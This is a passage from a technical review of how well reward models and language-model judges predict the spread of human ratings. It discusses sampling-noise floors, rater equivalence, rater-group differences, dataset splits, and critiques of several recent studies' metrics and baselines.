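p̂₂₀ − p̂₁₀₀ = 0.8 (p̂₂₀ − p̂₈₀).

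The variance of p̂₂₀ − p̂₈₀ is (1/20 + 1/80) p(1 − p), or 0.0625 p(1 − p). Multiplying by 0.8² gives 0.04 p(1 − p) for the comparison that Baan, Aziz and colleagues made.

| Prediction | Target | Expected squared error, divided by p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 votes | The 100 votes that contain them | 0.04 |
| 20 votes | The underlying rater distribution | 0.05 |
| 20 votes | 100 new votes | 0.06 |
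| 20 votes | The other 80 votes | 0.0625 |
| Perfect prediction | 100 votes | 0.01 |

The overlap makes the sample look closer to the votes than it is to the population. The difference is typically 20% smaller than it would be if the sample were compared with only the other 80 votes. Without the overlap, the expected TVD for an item on which people split 67/25/8 would rise from about 0.09 to 0.12.

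The main conclusion still holds after that correction, since the classifier's average TVD was 0.22 even after temperature scaling. The researchers also compared how the errors were spread across items. The error distributions of two different 20-vote samples were only 0.022 apart in TVD, while the classifier's error distribution was 0.500 from the first sample's before scaling and 0.454 after.

With a better model, the overlap could reverse the result. Suppose a model's real squared error is 0.04 p(1 − p), lower than the 0.05 p(1 − p) of a 20-rater sample. Noise in the 100 votes raises the model's score to 0.05 p(1 − p), so it looks worse than the sample, which scores 0.04 p(1 − p). Scoring both on the other 80 votes would rank them correctly, at 0.0525 p(1 − p) for the model and 0.0625 p(1 − p) for the sample.

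The choice of 20 votes is also arbitrary. A sample of 10 would have set an easier standard, and a sample of 50 a harder one. Baan, Aziz and colleagues describe the 20-vote sample as a classifier that is as good as it realistically gets, but a perfect prediction would have a quarter of the sample's measured error.

### Leaving one rater out

When each item has only a few raters, a researcher can hold out one rater at a time, compare that person with the others, and average the results. Kostikova and colleagues measured human performance on single labels this way, using the consensus of the remaining raters as the correct answer.

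However, the model must be scored against the same target as the held-out rater. Kostikova and colleagues scored models against the consensus of all the annotators, which is usually more stable than the consensus of all but one. Suppose five raters judge each item and the population splits 70/30. A model that always gives the popular answer will agree with the majority of all five raters 84% of the time, but with the majority of four only 78% of the time, with ties broken at random. Scoring the model against all five therefore raises its agreement even though its answers haven't changed.

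For predicted distributions, it makes more sense to use the remaining raters' votes as the prediction and the removed rater's vote as the target. Raw vote proportions are a poor prediction, because if four remaining raters were unanimous, every other answer would get zero probability, and the log loss would be infinite if the fifth rater disagreed.

### How many raters a model is worth

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, solve this problem as part of a more general benchmark. They ask how many people's votes it would take to predict another person's vote as well as the model does. Their name for this number was originally survey equivalence and is now rater equivalence. The calculation has four steps:

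1. Set aside one rater's vote on each item as the target.
2. Draw k of the other raters and convert their votes into a probability for each answer.
3. Calculate the log loss of these probabilities, and of the model's prediction, on the target vote.
4. Repeat with different raters and different values of k, then find the k at which the human panel matches the model.

Resnick and colleagues convert a panel's votes into a probability using the votes on other items. If two votes for yes and one for no were followed by another yes on 90% of the other items with those votes, a panel that votes this way predicts yes with 90% probability. They prove that, with enough items, no other method of combining anonymous votes has a lower expected log loss. A worse method would make the panels' predictions less accurate and so exaggerate the model's rater equivalence.

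The next table shows the average log loss of the best human panels in a population where every split between two answers is equally common.

| Raters on the panel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (nats) | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.606 | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.564 | 0.539 | 0.500 |

A model with a log loss of 0.60 scores between a panel of two raters and a panel of three, and a straight line between those points gives 2.3. A panel of 2.3 raters has three people on 30% of the items and two on the rest. A model with a loss of 0.55 matches a panel of 7.1 raters. As the curve flattens, a small error in the loss changes the estimated number of raters more. An uncertainty of 0.01 either way gives a range of 1.9 to 2.8 raters for the first model, but 5.5 to 9.6 for the second.

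Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three published systems, including a classifier that predicts whether people will see a Wikipedia comment as a personal attack. The classifier was equivalent to 4.24 raters as published and 7.63 after recalibration, with a wide confidence interval. Its developers had found that it outperformed groups of three people but not groups of five. They had used the majority vote of ten raters as the target, and their sample contained more comments from blocked users.

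A second system predicted what percentage of people would call a news event "certainly accurate". After recalibration, its four possible predictions ranged only from 77.6% to 83.1%. It was worth 0.48 raters, meaning it worked as well as asking one person about 48% of the events and using the overall average of 79.7% for the rest.

The third was Reddit's voting system, which Resnick and colleagues used to predict which of two images people would prefer. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, but the system predicted only as well as a panel of 2.39 raters. When they used raw vote proportions as the human panels' predictions, the system appeared to match 11.41 raters, because small panels made overconfident predictions.

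Rater equivalence is easy to explain to someone deciding whether to replace a human panel, but it is specific to a dataset. If people agree on almost every item, one vote predicts the next one well, and a model may be equivalent to fewer raters than on a more varied dataset. The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few items. With n votes per item, the largest possible panel has n − 1 raters, so four votes per item can't distinguish a model equivalent to four raters from one equivalent to forty.

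Because the method treats votes as anonymous, the target rater on one item may be a panel member on another. The result therefore does not show how well the model would predict people from outside the dataset. The method also assumes that the goal is to match a randomly chosen person. For a question with a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, Resnick and colleagues recommend finding out the answer, at least for a sample of items.

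### Two groups judging the same answers

A model can predict held-out raters' judgments well but predict those of people recruited elsewhere poorly. Resnick and colleagues cite work by Sen and colleagues (2015), who found that algorithms that did well against labels from Amazon's crowd workers could do worse against labels from other groups.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of rater group changes preference labels. Each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons has votes from two crowd workers and two screened experts. To avoid breaking ties, Jha used the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and preferred opposite answers on 9.2%. In another dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and preferred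 opposite answers on 8.5%.

These percentages don't isolate the difference between groups, because with only two raters per group, the groups can reach opposite results by chance. Suppose crowd workers and experts came from one population in which 80% prefer A. Among comparisons where both pairs were unanimous, the pairs would choose opposite answers 11% of the time. A reversal rate of 9.2% is therefore compatible with no difference between the groups.

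The same votes could provide a better test. There are three ways to divide four raters into two pairs, so if the groups were interchangeable, a third of the two-to-two splits between A and B would fall along group lines. A higher share would show that the groups differ.

Jha's comparison with language model judges gives better evidence of a difference between the crowd and the experts. If the two groups were interchangeable, a judge should agree equally often with both, apart from chance. All three judges agreed more often with the crowd majority than with the expert majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, and none of the confidence intervals included zero. This could mean that the judges' preferences are closer to the crowd's or that the expert labels are noisier. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all comparisons.

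Jha also ranked the six language models whose answers appear in MultiPref, and the order was the same with either group's votes. Matching rankings are weak evidence that the groups vote alike on individual items, since opposite differences can cancel in a model's average. The match may also be partly due to chance, as Jha estimates that changing the group would alter the order in 28% of cases with six models and 86% with ten.

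Differences can also appear within one dataset. Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement in DICES-350 by entropy and found that white raters agreed with one another more than other groups did, and multiracial raters less. Pool size alone would produce the opposite pattern, making the 13 multiracial raters, the smallest group, appear to agree more than the 25 white raters, the largest.

The makeup of the pool also affects what p means. Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters across age and ethnic groups rather than a representative sample of the American public, and 49 of the 104 remaining raters were from Generation Z. A model could predict this pool accurately and still be wrong about the country. If the groups vote differently, a researcher who wants national figures has to weight each group's votes by its share of the population.

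### Which splits the public datasets allow

| Dataset | Votes per item | Rater identities released? | Possible splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | No, only vote counts | Items, votes |
| DICES-350 | 123, or 104 after quality checks | Yes, with demographics | Items, votes, raters, demographic groups |
| DICES-990 | 60–70 | Yes, with demographics | Items, votes, raters, India and the United States |
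| Infinity-Chat (*Artificial Hivemind*) | 25 | Collected, but check the release | Prompts, votes, and raters if the release has identities |
| MultiPref | 4 | Yes | Items, votes, raters, crowd workers and experts |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 | No | Items, and votes where individual ratings are available |
| PRISM | 1 | Yes | Items, raters, groups of participants |

DICES-350 supports the widest range of splits because every rater judged every conversation. However, its set of items is small and unusual, with 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke an unsafe answer. DICES-990 has more conversations, but each of its 173 raters saw only some of them. Holding out a group of raters therefore leaves different numbers of test votes on different conversations, and the researcher has to correct for noise using each conversation's own number.

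Infinity-Chat contains two sets of judgments about answers to 50 prompts. One has 15 individually rated answers per prompt, and the other has 10 pairs of answers per prompt. Holding out ten prompts would set aside 150 rated answers and 100 pairs. Each answer or pair has 25 votes, which give it a fairly precise score, but a test on ten prompts provides little evidence about the full range of questions that people ask chatbots.

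With MultiPref, a researcher can train a model on crowd votes and test it on expert votes for new comparisons. Each comparison has two votes from each group, the minimum for an unbiased estimate of squared error within a group. Pooling all four votes gives crowd workers and experts equal weight. If 80% of crowd workers and 40% of experts prefer A, the expected pooled share is 60%, which is wrong for both groups.

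Jha describes the HelpSteer2 release as averaged scores without annotator identities, although Zhang and colleagues did analyse individual votes. Those votes can be split at random within each item, but without identities nobody can check whether the same people appear on both sides.

In PRISM, each conversation has a single participant, so no two people judge the same item. A researcher can still hold out participants or whole groups and compare models by their log loss on the held-out votes. But with one vote per item, the researcher can't measure how far a prediction is from p, and there is no second rater to provide a human benchmark.

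## What tests of reward models and language model judges have found

Zhang and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests of whether reward models recognise disagreement, using four raters per pair from MultiPref and three to five from HelpSteer2. Most later studies have used similar numbers of raters, and some have used fewer. For example, in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained and tested judges on MT-Bench, where a pair of answers may have only one vote.

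| Study | Models | Votes per item | Main metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward models built on Llama-3-8B | 4, or 3–5 | AUROC | Reward models with one number per answer |
| Chen and colleagues | Judges built on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3.1-8B | 5, or as few as 1 | KL | The same models trained on majority labels |
| Ni and colleagues | Prompted models with 8 to 671 billion parameters | At least 4 | Error in the predicted share, variance correlation | Similar models without reasoning |
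| Li and colleagues | Judges built on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B | 10, from a language model | Squared error | Temperature scaling |
| Jiang and colleagues | Language models, reward models and judges | 25 | Correlation with the average rating | The same models on all answers |
| Wang and colleagues | A diffusion reward model | 3–5 | JSD, Manhattan and Wasserstein distance | One fixed distribution for every answer |

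Five of the studies score predicted shares or predicted disagreement, but none of them reports a noise floor or a result for held-out raters. Readers can often estimate a rough floor from the pool size, and it changes what some of the results mean.

### Recognising items that divide people

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC for detecting contested pairs on HelpSteer2, where their five-rating classifier scored 0.648 and a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.489. The gain was 0.12 on MultiPref, where their model with a mean and standard deviation for each answer scored 0.615 and Skywork, the better of two large public reward models they tested, scored 0.494.

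The conventional models probably fell below 0.5 because a small gap between the two rewards was used to identify contested pairs, and the gap is smallest when raters agree on a tie. One conventional model, trained by regression on HelpSteer2, predicted an average gap of 0.86 points when most raters called the pair a tie, 1.34 when raters were strongly divided and 1.57 when they agreed on a winner. A reward model that gives each answer a single number cannot distinguish pairs where raters have no preference from pairs where they strongly disagree.

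The test set had 500 pairs from each dataset. If 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were contested, as in the full dataset, there were about 75 contested pairs. With that many pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.648 is roughly 0.58 to 0.72. The advantage over the Bradley-Terry model is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier's lead over the model with standard deviations (0.582) is too small to establish with so few contested pairs.

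Chance also affects which pairs count as contested, so even a perfect model would score well below 1. Suppose 30% of a population strongly prefers A, 30% strongly prefers B, and the rest have weak preferences or none. The pair counts as contested if its pool of raters includes at least one person from each strong group, which happens in 38% of pools of three, 55% of pools of four and 67% of pools of five. HelpSteer2 mixes all three sizes, so the models partly had to predict how many people rated each pair.

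For the MultiPref pairs, Zhang and colleagues trained the model with standard deviations to predict what share of raters would call a pair a tie, prefer one answer slightly or prefer it strongly. They scored only its choice of winner and its AUROC for detecting contested pairs, so they did not measure how accurate the predicted shares were. They also compared it with a model trained by the older method from *Distributional Preference Learning*, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. On HelpSteer2, the older method was almost as good at detecting contested pairs (0.573 against 0.582), but it picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the model with standard deviations.

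Two later studies also used HelpSteer2 and found that models were similarly weak at recognising disagreement. Wang and colleagues checked whether the ratings sampled from their model for each answer fell into separate groups. They did for 55.5% of answers whose human helpfulness ratings were at least two points apart, and for 37.6% of the others. As a yes-or-no test for wide disagreement, this has an AUROC of 0.59. Among the answers it flags, 53% would have human ratings that far apart, compared with about 43% of all answers.

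Ni and colleagues correlated each model's predicted spread with the spread of at least four raters' preferences. On HelpSteer2, the best prompted language model reached a correlation of 0.23. Two small models trained on the raters' votes reached only 0.003 and 0.020 there, with a training set of only 1,250 pairs. On the study's hate speech and emotion data, the small models did better than or about as well as the best prompted models.

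### A diffusion model against one fixed distribution

Wang and colleagues compared predicted ratings with human ones. Their reward model combines a language model with 7.5 billion parameters, which they left unchanged, and a small network with 12 million parameters that turns random noise into rewards. They trained the network on 569,000 examples rated for up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence. To make the comparison, they sorted the model's sampled rewards into HelpSteer2's five ratings, from 0 to 4.

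They compared it with three simple predictions: the overall distribution of ratings ("fixed distribution"), the same bell curve for every answer, and a single rating. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Prediction | JSD | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness** | | | |
| Diffusion model | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.804 |
| Fixed distribution | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.030 |
| Fixed bell curve | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.032 |
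| Single rating | – | 1.407 | – |
| **Correctness** | | | |
| Diffusion model | 0.251 | 1.006 | 0.846 |
| Fixed distribution | 0.224 | 0.994 | 1.019 |
| Fixed bell curve | 0.252 | 1.052 | 1.024 |
| Single rating | 0.415 | 1.386 | 0.995 |

The two missing values are probably misprints. For helpfulness, the paper gives the single rating a JSD of 0.254 and a Wasserstein distance of 1.032, the same values as in the row above. The JSD cannot be right, because an average Manhattan distance of 1.407 implies an average JSD of at least 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits, whatever the predictions were. The Wasserstein distance could be right, but it is not reliable without a correction from the authors.

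On helpfulness, the diffusion model does better than the fixed distribution by all three metrics, though by only 0.016 in JSD. On correctness, it does better by Wasserstein distance but worse by the other two. A model can do better by Wasserstein distance and worse by JSD if its predictions are close to the raters' scores but often miss the exact rating. For example, if all raters give an answer a 4, a prediction that they will all give it a 3 has a Wasserstein distance of 1 and the maximum JSD, 0.693 nats. A prediction that gives all five ratings equal probability has a Wasserstein distance of 2 but a JSD of only 0.423.

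The next table gives a perfect model's expected scores under three sets of assumptions, to help estimate how much of the diffusion model's error comes from the small pools. In the "moderate" case, every answer's ratings spread over four neighbouring points in shares of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, though the centre may differ between answers. In the "mixed" cases, raters agree completely on half the answers and spread evenly over all five ratings on the rest. In all three cases, the share of answers with helpfulness ratings at least two points apart roughly matches the observed 43%.

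| Population | Raters | Ratings two or more points apart | JSD floor (nats) | Wasserstein floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 49% | 0.168 | 0.557 |
| Mixed | 3 | 38% | 0.116 | 0.435 |
| Mixed | 5 | 48% | 0.074 | 0.297 |

Noise could therefore account for a third to more than three-quarters of the model's JSD of 0.215. The diffusion model closes between 10% and 25% of the gap between the fixed distribution and a perfect model when measured by JSD, and between 31% and 48% when measured by Wasserstein distance. A simulation based on the real ratings would narrow these ranges.

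With so few raters, the metrics can also favour a wrong prediction. JSD tends to give better scores to predictions that are somewhat too sharp, which should put a broad fixed distribution at a disadvantage. So the small number of raters probably doesn't explain why the fixed distribution won on correctness, but it may have contributed to the diffusion model's narrow win on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these distances. Rescoring the same predictions with the Cramér distance would remove the bias.

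The study also lacks the most important baseline for a distributional reward model, which is a version that keeps the model's average rating for each answer but gives every answer the same spread. The researchers would need this comparison to show that the predicted spread is useful, because even a conventional reward model could beat a distribution that is fixed for all answers by predicting higher ratings for better ones.

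The sampling method makes the spread harder to interpret. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the text and once without it, and the sampler multiplies the difference by a constant. With a constant of 1, the sampler draws from the distribution that the network learned. A high value exaggerates the effect of the text and usually makes samples less varied. The researchers use 7 by default because it gave the best accuracy on RewardBench v2, a test of choosing the best answer (65.6%, against 57.6% with a constant of 1). If they kept this default for the comparison with human ratings, they tested a distorted version of the learned distribution.

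The samples help predict when the model will choose the wrong answer. On pairs from one benchmark that differ in helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1% when the model skipped the 30% of pairs it was least sure about. A conventional reward model could also skip pairs with similar rewards, but the researchers did not test how well that works. When the model had to choose every time, penalising answers with widely spread samples raised accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

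### Training judges on the votes

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned judges to match vote proportions by minimising KL divergence, with a small extra penalty for missing the majority label. To avoid treating proportions from a few votes as exact, they used adversarial training, which at each step replaced the proportions with the nearby distribution that the model fitted worst. They tested the judges on SNLI, MNLI, ratings of news summaries (SummEval) and preferences between chatbot answers (MT-Bench). The table shows KL for Qwen2.5-7B, and its last row gives the highest KL possible for a prediction that gives every label equal probability.

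| Judge | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Trained on majority labels | 0.715 | 0.742 | 0.743 | 0.833 |
| Trained on vote proportions | 0.334 | 0.271 | 0.639 | 0.831 |
| Vote proportions and adversarial training | 0.324 | 0.243 | 0.525 | 0.675 |
| Equal probabilities, at most | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.10 |

Without fine-tuning, the judge did worse on every dataset than a model that gives all answers the same probability. GPT-4o did too, with a KL between 1.16 and 2.82. These judges' main fault was overconfidence, since they often chose the most popular answer (Qwen2.5 did so 83% of the time on SNLI). The exact KL values are less reliable because the researchers used the probabilities of only the five most likely next words. Any answer outside the top five therefore gets zero probability, and its KL depends on how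 the code handles zeros.

Training on vote proportions instead of majority labels cut KL divergence by more than half on SNLI and MNLI, but made almost no difference on MT-Bench (0.831 against 0.833). This is probably because many MT-Bench pairs have only one vote, so their vote proportions are the same as their majority labels. All of the improvement on MT-Bench came from adversarial training, which discourages fully confident predictions based on a single vote. Label smoothing might have had the same effect.

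Small rater pools also make it hard to tell how much of the remaining error is the model's and how much is sampling noise. With five raters, a perfect model would have an expected KL of 0.20 nats if people split 80/15/5 on every item and 0.10 if they split 95/4/1, so much of the best score on MNLI, 0.243, could be noise. With a single vote per pair, a perfect model's expected KL equals the entropy of the population, which is 0.80 for a 70/20/10 split. The best judge's 0.675 on MT-Bench could therefore be close to perfect or far from it, depending on how much people disagree.

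KL ranks models correctly on average with any number of votes, so noise does not undermine the comparison between the judges. The study's larger weakness is that the researchers did not recalibrate the judge trained on majority labels. On the Instagram comments in the study by Bisharat and colleagues, recalibration alone gave most of the benefit of training on vote proportions. The same may be true here, where accuracy hardly changed. On SNLI, it was 92.6% with majority labels and 93.0% with the full method.

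The data split may also have helped all the fine-tuned judges. The researchers used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. SummEval rates each summary on four qualities, including fluency and coherence, and the researchers counted each rating as a separate item. MT-Bench has only 80 questions. Unless they kept each summary or question on one side of the split, the judges had seen much of the test material in training. They also tried six values for each of two training settings and mention no separate validation set. If they chose the settings using test scores, the reported KL is slightly too low.

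### A calibrated judge without human votes

Li and colleagues included recalibration as a baseline, but most of their results do not concern human raters. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a language model, supplied ten votes on each of 1,000 test pairs. For each vote it took on one of seven personas, such as a safety advocate or a creative critic, with an "everyday user" four times as likely as any other. They also trained the judges on Gemini's votes. The test pairs were therefore new to the judges but the "rater" was the same, so a judge could do well by learning Gemini's voting patterns.

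The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. Both kinds of training used about 50,000 votes. Supervised training used ten votes on each of 5,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used one vote on each of 50,000.

| Method | Squared error | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 0.1162 | 0.1285 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0839 | 0.0827 |
| Supervised training | 0.0972 | 0.0972 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0764 | 0.0879 |

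The two metrics rank temperature scaling and reinforcement learning differently because they compare predictions with different targets. For ECE, the researchers left out pairs with five votes on each side and reduced the ten votes on every other pair to the majority answer, which penalises correct predictions on contested pairs. They calculated squared error from all ten votes on every pair, so it is the better measure of how accurate the predicted shares are.

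The sampling noise from ten votes adds at most 0.025 to the squared error. After subtracting that much, reinforcement learning still has a squared error of about 0.051, which corresponds to a typical error of 23 percentage points. The noise does not affect reinforcement learning's lead over temperature scaling.

Supervised training did worse than temperature scaling on Gemma and only slightly better on Qwen-2.5-7B (0.1143 against 0.1173). Li and colleagues attribute the success of reinforcement learning to the larger number of prompts. To check this, they reran it on Qwen with the 5,000 prompts that had ten votes each. It did worse than with 50,000 prompts and one vote each, which supports their explanation.

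One check in the study doesn't require human votes. The researchers showed each judge every pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. If a judge gives answer B a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.5 in the other, at least one of these is wrong, and the two are off by at least 10 percentage points on average. By this reasoning, Gemma's next-word probabilities were off by at least 9.6 points on average, and its probabilities after reinforcement learning by at least 5.1. A judge can pass this check and still predict people's judgments badly.

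Li and colleagues also used two sets of human votes, but didn't test the predicted shares for individual pairs on either. On PandaLM, which has votes from three experts on each pair, they compared the judges' choices only with the majority vote. Gemma agreed with the majority 73% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 66% for GPT-4. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, people preferred the older of two Gemma models 43.4% of the time, and the closest of the six methods predicted 36.6%. That prediction is an average over all prompts, so it doesn't show whether the judge could identify the prompts that divided people.

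### Whether reasoning helps

A model that writes out its reasoning could consider why people might disagree before it predicts how they will split. Ni and colleagues tested this with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They compared these models with ordinary chat models of the same sizes, which they tested with and without an instruction to reason first. The data included hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The table gives averages over five model sizes on HelpSteer2, where each model stated what share of raters would prefer one answer over another. Errors are in percentage points.

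| Model | Error, random pairs | Error, contested pairs | Variance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no reasoning | 25.4 | 27.2 | 0.143 |
| Chat model, reasoning first | 25.0 | 20.2 | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek-R1 series | 24.7 | 24.0 | 0.136 |

Across all datasets, asking chat models to reason first lowered their error in about 70% of comparisons, on both random and contested items. The R1 models did better than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons on contested items, and making the R1 models reason for longer did not reliably help. The researchers conclude that the kind of training used for the R1 models makes models significantly worse at predicting disagreement.

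On random items, however, the R1 models had the lower error in 62% of comparisons, a statistically significant advantage. A simple explanation for both results is that the R1 models make more decisive predictions, which increase error on items chosen for their divided votes and reduce it when most people agree.

The contested items also make a poor test of understanding because a constant prediction of 50% can never be off by more than 16.7 points on them. The best prompted model on each of the five datasets had an average error between 15.6 and 18.0 points. On three of the datasets, including HelpSteer2, no prompted model matched the constant prediction.

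The change in variance correlation is better evidence that reasoning helps chat models, since predicting a constant can't raise that correlation. The improvement on HelpSteer2 is small, from 0.143 to 0.177. The researchers also read 40 posts on which R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's answers treated all raters as applying the guidelines in the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react.

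Li and colleagues also found that reasoning had mixed effects. Including written reasoning in supervised training raised squared error from 0.097 to 0.103 for Gemma and lowered it from 0.114 to 0.103 for Qwen.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. However, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also predicted disagreement poorly in the 2026 study of emotion labels.

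### Single scores on answers that divide people

Most reward models and judges in use return a single score. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, the scores followed average human ratings less closely on answers that raters disagreed about, even among answers of similar overall quality.

The authors describe these models as less well "calibrated", but the test compares single scores with average ratings and does not involve predicted distributions. Some decline would appear even if a model judged divisive answers as accurately as others, because the average ratings of divisive answers vary less.

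Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge can consistently favor one kind of answer where people are likely to disagree. They used their five-rating classifier to pick out the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, whose answers were most likely to divide people, and then read them. In 21 cases, some models had complied with a request that others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the answer that complied. In six others, a model had asked the user to clarify a vague request, and the judge preferred a different answer in five of them.

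These examples show how a judge can turn a disputed policy into a consistent penalty. They are weaker evidence that the classifier can find divisive prompts, because the researchers did not read a random sample of other prompts for comparison, and no human raters voted on the answers.

*Artificial Hivemind* has 25 votes per pair, which would allow a stronger test in which a judge predicts what share of people will prefer each answer. If ten of those votes were used to choose the divisive pairs, the remaining 15 would give a noise floor for squared error of at most 0.017, compared with 0.0625 for the four votes in MultiPref.
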